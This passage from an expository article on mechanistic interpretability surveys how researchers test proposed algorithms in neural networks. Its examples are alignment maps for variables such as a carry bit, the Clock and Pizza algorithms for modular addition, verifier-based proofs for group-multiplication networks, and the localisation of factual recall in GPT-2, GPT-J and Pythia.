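Here the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of zero along the separating direction, each at least d away, and s is the threshold beyond which the steering direction determines the output. The largest activation along the steering direction is m. The gap is the smallest distance from any activation to the steering threshold, and the spread is the largest difference within one group along the separating direction. The map has to amplify the difference between the groups, which is at least 2d, enough to move an activation by up to m + s. It must not amplify differences within a group enough to push activations across the steering threshold. The inequality means that some amount of amplification meets both requirements. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers pure rotations.

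In a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters, a map that rotates the activation and then linearly transforms just two coordinates made gender control the verb's number. Rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The same kind of map also succeeded on a plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and a natural guess is that it uses a variable for carrying a one. If so, inserting "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In the *MIB* benchmark, rotations had failed to align this variable, but the slightly richer map aligned it well in layer 20.

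Sutter, Yao and colleagues then checked whether the model uses the two coordinates found with the map. They set the coordinates to many values and plotted the resulting answers. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, inputs lay in the region that produces their own answer. Removing the two carry dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average. They note that self-repair could hide a real contribution. The map could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes it hard to treat the original success as evidence that the model carries.

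They argue that this weakens Wu and colleagues' defence, since a test that accepts any suitable pair of directions gives little evidence about which variables a network uses. Their directions need not be disconnected or dormant, so removing a disconnected part may not expose them. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, offer a way to sort such cases. Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise it as a distinction between harmless changes in directions that later layers ignore and harmful changes that activate hidden pathways. The main weakness of the argument is that "causally unrelated" has no precise definition for two directions in a network. The term is clear for gender and verb number, but less so for carrying. The model might also store a carry variable in a non-linear form that this map missed.

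### Reading a reported accuracy

Some papers still treat a high score as sufficient. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) says that high IIA means "the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues warn that even a well-designed metric can validate structure no more meaningful than a random baseline if the target of the claim is vague. A reader can look for these controls:

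| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score for always giving the commonest answer | High accuracy from unbalanced prompts | Any map that does better than guessing |
| Same search on a network with random weights | A map that does the computing itself | Unrelated directions that exist only after training |
| Swaps with new names, numbers and templates | Memorised training examples | Inactive routes that work on new inputs too |
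| Scores for simpler and richer maps | Results that depend on the map's flexibility | Which map matches the network's encoding |
| Patching the whole component, and the direction without its disconnected part | Inactive routes like the one in MLP layer 8 | Links between two directions that later layers read |
| Removing the swapped dimensions | Dimensions that the network doesn't need | Real contributions hidden by self-repair |
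| Same search for an algorithm that the network cannot be using | A method that accepts almost anything | Errors specific to the plausible algorithm |

Picking the best of several layers and training runs can also inflate a score, as in the Alpaca study. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a model for a carry variable in four-digit addition. It avoided this problem by comparing three training runs on a tuning set and fixing the intervention before measuring it on new problems. Accuracy for the two versions was 3.1% and 9.4% on the tuning set and 1.6% and 12.5% on the new problems, and the paper reported that neither intervention transferred reliably.

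## Modular addition and group multiplication, where the algorithm itself was revised

Researchers need alignment maps because they cannot read a language model's variables directly from its activations. In a small network trained only on modular addition or on combining permutations, they can inspect every weight and run every possible input. Even so, they have proposed conflicting algorithms for such networks and have had to revise several of them.

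The best-studied task is modular addition. Adding two numbers mod 113 means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model reads a, b and an equals sign, and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. It soon memorised the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

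### Addition as rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers around circles and adds them as angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle each number lies from the one before. For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

1. The embedding weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
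2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these values and combine the products:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The network then adds up the results for all its frequencies. If it weighted them equally, the score would be

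score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the frequencies k

Every term is 1 if c is the right answer, and less than 1 otherwise. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. An attention head can do this multiplication because its output is an attention weight times a copied vector, and both can vary with the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads do this, each at a single frequency, while the other two mainly make the embeddings larger.

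For 3 + 6 mod 7 with k = 1, each number is 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees further around the circle than the one before.

- For 3, the cosine is −0.90 and the sine is 0.43.
- For 6, the cosine is 0.62 and the sine is −0.78.
- Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the position of 2 on the circle.
- Step 3 gives 2 a score of 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

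### Why the network uses several frequencies

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but with 113 possible answers the lead is tiny. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full circle. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with these scores:

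| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer wrong by 8 | Answer wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

An answer wrong by 16 gets the highest total of all the wrong answers, so the lead grows from 0.002 to about 2.4.

### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues support this algorithm with four kinds of evidence:

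1. **Periodic weights and activations.** The embedding weights are concentrated at six frequencies, of which later parts of the network use five. Attention weights, neuron activations and logits also rise and fall periodically as a and b change. This suggests which quantities the network works with, but leaves open what it does with them.
2. **The weights from neurons to logits.** These weights consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activations along these directions closely follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explain 93% to 98% of the variance. So the MLP layer already holds the sum as an angle, and the output weights only have to compare it with each answer.
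3. **Individual neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explains more than 85% of the variance. The output weights of these neurons have the same frequency. This shows that the network handles the frequencies largely separately.
4. **Ablation.** Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. This shows that the network depends on the proposed quantities and doesn't need the rest.

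The researchers also replaced the 433 neurons' activations with the values from the fitted formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. As in the copy-suppression test on head 10.7, they then kept only the part of the neurons' activity that the explanation describes, here the terms for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and the loss fell by 77%.

They then used the algorithm to study training by measuring, at each stage, the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the logits. This loss began to fall well before the loss on unseen pairs did. The network was therefore building the general method for thousands of steps while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, and that accuracy rose suddenly when the network shed what it had memorised.

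Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. This is about as thorough as evidence for a proposed algorithm gets. But the evidence comes mostly from networks with ordinary attention, and a small change to the architecture leads networks to learn a different algorithm.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the name "Clock" for the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. They trained networks on addition mod 59 and compared two in detail. Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. Model A was the same except that its attention weights were constant, so its attention could only add the two embeddings. Both learned to arrange the numbers in circles and got every sum right.

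Model A cannot use attention to multiply. Zhong and colleagues found that it uses another algorithm, which they call the Pizza:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the point halfway between them.
3. Find which line through the centre of the circle this point lies on. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line.

A clock face shows why this works. For 2 + 4 = 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 3, at 0.87 of the radius. For 7 + 11, which is also 6 on a clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 9, at half the radius. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, which represents 6.

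The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

Its direction gives half of the angle the network needs, and the factor in front can be negative, which flips the point to the other side. Taking absolute values solves both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. An MLP layer can compute absolute values easily. Its neurons apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For each frequency, the two algorithms give these scores:

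Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer always scores 1 in the Clock, but in the Pizza its score depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. On the clock face, it is 0.87 for 2 + 4, 0.5 for 7 + 11 and 0 for 0 + 6, because 0 and 6 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is also the centre, although 3 + 9 has a different answer, so this circle cannot distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another.

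*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes Clocks from Pizzas by the output of the attention layer. In a Clock, attention has already added the angles, which requires multiplying parts of the embeddings, whereas in a Pizza it has only added the embeddings as vectors.

### Measurements that separate them

The Pizza's score for the right answer varies with a − b, while the Clock's doesn't. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They group the pairs by a − b, compute the standard deviation of the right answer's logit within each group, and average over the groups. They then divide by the standard deviation over all pairs:

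distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

If the logit depends only on a − b, the score is 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat scores up to about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher scores as typical of the Clock.

Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two responses are the same in the Pizza, which adds the embeddings, but usually differ in the Clock, which multiplies parts of one by parts of the other. The average cosine similarity of the two responses was 99% for Model A and 33% for Model B. Zhong and colleagues use this measure to rule out the Clock, and distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza.

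They also tested both formulas by keeping only one circle in Model A's embeddings and comparing the resulting logits with each formula's predictions. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula, though wrong for this network, explained 75%. With one circle, Model A got 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, Model A reached 91% and Model B reached 100%.

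To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention:

attention used = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

One-layer networks learned the Pizza when α was low and the Clock when it was high, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks learned the Pizza up to higher values of α. Some networks may also use the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others.

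These results cover only networks with circular embeddings. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained qualified, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers were embedded along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the analysis of those networks' algorithms to future work. So they didn't identify the algorithm that most of their networks use, even for a task this simple.

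### One scheme for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that leave the same remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

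Because 113 is prime, the numbers modulo 113 don't form useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues instead define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so an approximate coset around the answer c could be c − 16, c − 8, c, c + 8 and c + 16. At frequency 35, neighbours differ by 42, so the approximate coset around c is different. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and c has the strongest support across all of them.

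They assume that each neuron's input is a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one for a and one for b. They prove that such neurons fire only on approximate cosets in the first layer, and on combinations of them in later layers. They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it chooses m frequencies at random and weights them equally. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

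m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the number of possible answers. For n = 113, a lead of one tenth and a probability of one half, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. The networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to five. Training doesn't choose frequencies at random, so the match is only rough. But McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of frequencies in Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks grows with the logarithm of n, as the formula predicts.

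This is good evidence that the networks share a general scheme, but it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish two algorithms. The right answer's logit still depends much more on a − b in one kind of network than in the other. McCracken and colleagues treat such differences as details of implementation, like whether a program searches a graph using a linked list or a queue. In the Alpaca study, too, algorithms at two levels of detail could both be correct. The general scheme is more useful for predicting how many frequencies a new network will learn, but Zhong and colleagues' formulas are needed to predict which sums it will get wrong when one of its circles is removed.

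Multiplication mod a prime shows how the choice of analysis can make an algorithm look more complicated than it is. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it use all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to analysing the network with waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 mod 7. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product, 8, is 3⁶, and both equal 1 mod 7. The network can therefore multiply two numbers by adding their exponents around a circle.

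### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

The integers mod 113 form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five items, where combining two elements means carrying out one rearrangement after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Two teams studied networks with one hidden layer that receive two elements x and y and must output their product xy, and they proposed different algorithms for the same task and architecture.

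Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the circular algorithm for modular addition. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, these can be the matrices that rotate a plane. In the proposed algorithm, the network

1. turns x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y),
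2. multiplies them, which gives ρ(xy), and
3. scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), meaning the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

The trace is largest when xyz⁻¹ is the identity, that is, when z = xy. For a rotation by an angle t, the trace is 2 cos t, so for modular addition the algorithm gives the same cosine scores as before. The main evidence is that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of a single irreducible representation, one that cannot be split into smaller representations.

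Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the weights are also nearly constant on cosets. One coset in S5 contains the 24 rearrangements that send item 2 to position 4. In their account, a neuron tied to this coset stays silent if xy belongs to it, and otherwise fires and raises the scores of all answers outside it. Every neuron that fires therefore raises the score of the right answer, while each wrong answer misses some of the increases, so the network finds the answer without multiplying matrices.

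### A third algorithm

For *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (not the Alpaca researchers) trained 100 such networks on S5. All of them had both of the reported weight patterns, so both earlier teams had described the neurons correctly. But neither had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' description allowed many choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers, and omitted the constant the network adds to each logit.

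Wu and colleagues found additional structure in what they call ρ-sets. A ρ-set is a collection of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange among themselves. For S4, the rearrangements of four items, one ρ-set is the four corners of a tetrahedron. For S5, the simplest useful one is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A group of neurons shares one fixed vector a, and at least one neuron belongs to each pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, which makes 25 pairs. Together these neurons compute

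score(z) = −Σ [ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ ] × ReLU( a · (b − b′) ), summed over all pairs b, b′

If z = xy, then x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, and the matrix leaves b′ unchanged. The value in square brackets is then largest when b = b′, but the ReLU factor is 0 for those pairs, so the largest values don't reduce the score. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some of the vectors, and large values can appear in pairs whose ReLU factor is positive, which the minus sign turns into a penalty. For some representations, including this one for S5, Wu and colleagues prove that no wrong answer can score higher than the right one.

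A neuron's weights for one input have the ρ-set form exactly when they have both of the earlier patterns. The new account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, networks learn one of the two four-dimensional irreducible representations of S5 much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete set of neurons needs 25 pairs for the common one and 100 for the rare one. Across the representations of S5, the frequency with which networks learn each one follows the size of its smallest ρ-set, not its dimension.

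### Interventions that could not decide

Stander and colleagues had backed up the coset account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks trained to add mod 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that such an algorithm could use. These are the average accuracies over 128 runs for each group:

| Intervention | S5 | Addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
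| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions had the same effects in networks that cannot use the coset algorithm, so the original results could not support it over the alternatives. For instance, swapping the weights in S5 should break any algorithm, because xy and yx are usually different. A different outcome could have counted against the coset account, but the outcome Stander and colleagues found was just as likely if the account was wrong.

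### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Wu and colleagues used another test, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A correct explanation should make it possible to prove that a network is accurate without trying every input. The researchers write a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower the bound but cannot raise it above the true accuracy.

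Two verifiers work without any explanation of the network. One always returns 0%, which is a valid lower bound on accuracy but an uninformative one. The other runs the network on every pair of inputs and returns the exact accuracy. An explanation has to lead to a high bound in less time than this full check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess both the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation.

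For the ρ-set account, the verifier works like this:

1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network's right answer leads every wrong one. In this network the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, and a single run is enough.
3. For each pair x and y, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
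4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

If the margin on a pair is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 6, the real network must be right on that pair. If they could reduce it by 12, the pair doesn't count towards the bound, even if the network gets it right. The bound is the share of pairs on which the network must be right by this test.

The full check has to compute 120 logits for each of 14,400 pairs. Its running time grows with the cube of the group's size, while the ρ-set verifier's grows with the square. These are the averages over the 100 networks:

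| Verifier | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full check | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, only the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The ρ-set average combines bounds near 100% for about half of the networks with bounds of 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not follow their account. In some, the vector a differed between neurons, and in others, some of the pairs b and b′ had no neuron. They looked for these deviations after seeing the poor bounds, so the 91.7% partly reflects which networks they left out. The poor bounds were still informative, because all 100 networks have the two patterns from the earlier studies, and looking at single neurons would not have shown that half of them work differently.

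A low bound is weaker evidence than a high one, because whoever turns an informal explanation into a verifier may have to make cautious assumptions about anything the explanation leaves out. For the coset account, the idealised networks did have a positive margin, but their possible differences from the real networks were much larger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. The 0% bound therefore shows that this version of the account is incomplete, but its claims about cosets could still be true.

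Checking these networks on every input takes about two seconds, so the time a proof saves is useful only as a measure of understanding. A language model cannot be checked on every input, so a proof of its accuracy would be useful in itself, but the method has not come close to that scale. Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer transformers without MLP layers, and the main obstacle they found was that small errors with no recognisable pattern add up under worst-case assumptions. They suggest that future work could replace the guarantee with an estimate of how large such errors typically are.

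## Factual recall and multiple-choice answering in large models

Researchers have also located the components that recall facts, and those that choose the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, in models far larger than the modular-addition networks. In both cases they then tried to find out what the components represent, what operation they perform, and why together they give the right answer.

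### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked which activations GPT-2 XL depends on when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run has random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). They restored one activation at a time to its clean value and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

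The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP layer's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped subjects and showed that such peaks depend partly on the noise.

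Meng and colleagues also restored the stream in a low layer while holding the later MLP layers at that token to their noisy outputs. The restoration then lost its effect, so the network depends on what these MLP layers compute. Holding the attention layers to their noisy outputs made no such difference.

They proposed that middle MLP layers "store" facts, in the sense that each layer takes in a vector identifying the subject and outputs memorised properties of it, which attention later copies to the last token. This claim goes beyond what tracing measured, which was how far restoring an activation brings back the answer when the input no longer identifies the subject. Suppose the middle layers only identified which tower the tokens name, and a later attention head supplied the city. Restoring the layers' output would still bring back "Seattle", because the head uses the tower's identity to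 produce the city.

To test the storage claim, Meng and colleagues edited the weights. They treated an MLP layer's second weight matrix W as a memory in which a key vector k, standing for the subject, retrieves a value vector. To make the Space Needle retrieve a value v that leads to "Paris", they changed the matrix to

W new = W + (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ( (C⁻¹k)ᵀ k )

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v. C comes from the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text and keeps the effect on other keys small. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

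The edit shows that the layer's weights can produce a chosen answer, but not that the old answer came from them. The new output might overpower the old one or act through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that tracing results are poor predictors of which layers researchers can edit successfully.

### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and about 1,200 facts that each model completes correctly. Besides the probability of the answer, they used two measures:

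- The attributes rate shows how much a vector at the subject's last token reveals about the subject. They converted the vector into scores for every token, took the 50 highest, and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".
- The extraction rate is the share of facts for which some attention layer, writing to the last token, raises the model's eventual answer more than any other token.

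| Intervention | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the last token from attending to the subject, in middle and upper layers | Probability of the answer | Falls by up to 60% |
| Stop it from attending to the other words, in somewhat earlier layers | Probability of the answer | Falls by 35% to 45% |
| Set ten early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token | Attributes rate | Falls by about 88% |
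| Set ten attention layers to zero there | Attributes rate | Falls by less than 30% |
| Stop the last token from attending to the subject, in all layers | Extraction rate | Falls from 68.2% to 30.2% |

Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. The prompt's last token receives information about the relation, such as "is owned by". Attention heads then use the relation to pick out the right attribute. Before the third step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens the subject's vector promotes, so the heads do more than copy the top candidate.

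This account changes the storage claim by giving a large role to MLP layers lower than those Meng and colleagues had emphasised, and by placing some facts in attention heads. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL, at least one head's weights link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. The attributes rate is less reliable evidence, because converting a vector from the middle of the network into token scores is only an approximation. It also measures what an observer can decode, which may differ from what later layers use.

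Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that several independent mechanisms each push towards the right answer, and that the model adds up their contributions.

### How do five layers turn a name into a sport?

Neither tracing nor the three steps explains how MLP layers get from a name to an attribute. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this for one kind of fact in Pythia 2.8B. They gave the model prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only athletes for whom it put more than 50% probability on the right sport.

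The researchers chose names because a single token is rarely enough to determine the answer. Many people are named "Michael" or "Jordan", so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can recall anything about Michael Jordan. The researchers also expected superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

The Google DeepMind team first narrowed down where the model looks up an athlete's sport. They found that head 16.20 reads the sport from the last token of the athlete's name. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The classifier could already identify most athletes' sports after layer 6. Attention from layer 2 onwards and the words before the name hardly mattered for the lookup. For two-token names, this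 left five MLP layers, 2 to 6, which receive roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. These layers, with about 50,000 neurons, got 86% of the sports right.

The team then tested two hypotheses about what happens inside them.

**Single-step lookup.** Some neurons might recognise a full name directly. A neuron that computes ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 for "Michael" and j is 1 for "Jordan", fires only when both are present. Such neurons would then output everything the model knows about the person. To save space, each neuron would respond to many names, and each name would have its own combination of neurons. The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions:

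1. The five layers should work in parallel, without using one another's results. But mean-ablating the connections between them significantly reduced performance, especially the connections from layer 2.
2. The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that are both years.
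3. The neurons that feed head 16.20 should combine the two names themselves. To test this, the team measured

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Jordans) − (other Michaels) + (neither name)

Each term is a neuron's average value on names of that kind. A neuron that only adds m and j has an excess of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If a neuron fires only for the full name, its excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The neurons' own non-linear step contributed a median of about 23% of their excess, so earlier layers had usually done most of the combining.

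The evidence against this hypothesis is strong because three different predictions failed, though the researchers caution that the test of the third involved many subjective choices.

**Hash and lookup.** The team then considered whether the early layers scramble each name into a vector unrelated to those of similar names, as a hash function does in software, so that later layers can look it up. Scrambling avoids a problem that arises when a neuron adds a value for the first name to a value for the surname and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold t. If the neuron fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four values add up to more than 2t, so it must also fire for at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan".

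The layers did not act as a pure hash, which would contain no information about sport and would treat famous and unknown names alike. A linear classifier predicted the sport better from layer to layer and beat chance at every stage, and MLP outputs were larger for known names even in layer 1. The layers did, however, partly break up the sum of the two names' contributions. On a scale from 0% for an output that simply adds these contributions to 100% for one with no additive structure, most layers scored 60% to 70%, well above layers with random weights.

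One neuron in layer 5 fires more for baseball players than for other athletes. Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron seems partly to look up the sport and partly to amplify information that earlier layers had already produced. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on "External" in "External Links", so the label "baseball neuron" is accurate only within the athlete task.

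The researchers rejected the strict version of the hash-and-lookup hypothesis but could neither confirm nor refute a looser one, in which early layers scramble names while also adding some information about sport. One experiment seemed to support the looser version but did not distinguish it from the alternative.

### Why a lookup may have no steps to find

After six to seven months of full-time work in total, the team essentially gave up on explaining the five layers. They argue that there may be little to find in them. In modular addition, a number's position on a circle helps with every sum that includes it, so a network gains from computing it. But knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help to work out Donovan Mitchell's team.

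The Google DeepMind team distinguishes microfeatures, such as "is Michael Jordan", from macrofeatures, which many examples share and which can support a general rule. If a macrofeature available to the network predicted an athlete's sport, the network could generalise from it, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. In a pure memorisation task, the useful intermediate activations can therefore only be mixtures of microfeatures, such as

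3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

Listing each neuron's value for every athlete describes the neurons exactly. But such a list is no simpler than a table of athletes and their sports, so it doesn't explain how the layers work.

The argument follows from the definition of memorisation, so it applies to Pythia only to the extent that the athlete task is memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that the task is not pure memorisation, since a surname alone predicts the sport better than guessing does, and a name's cultural origin may help too. The argument also does not rule out other kinds of structure. For example, each neuron might make a weak, independent guess at the sport, with the network adding up the guesses. The team had no efficient way to search through such possibilities, and 1,500 athletes is a small sample for working out what 50,000 neurons do. They also trained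 small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and found these networks no easier to interpret.

*Fact Finding* therefore shows that the located layers' output represents the athlete's sport in a form that head 16.20 reads. The operation is known only as a mapping from names to attributes, and why the weights give the right sport for each name remains unexplained. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating these layers as a black box, much as researchers already treat the table that turns single tokens into vectors, and studying how later layers use the result. In a later comment under the post, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had moved him away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

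### Work on recall since 2025

Some later descriptions of recall are simpler than these results allow. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a single weight between a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron and an "in San Francisco" neuron could encode a fact, and describes recall through MLP layers as "empirically validated". The experiments do support a central role for MLP layers, but in Pythia 2.8B they are evidence against a mechanism as simple as one weight per fact. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents a similar account explicitly as an idealised case, in which a single MLP layer at the token "Jordan" combines the two names and retrieves "plays basketball". This is close to the single-step hypothesis. The paper acknowledges that superposition may seem to undermine the mechanism.

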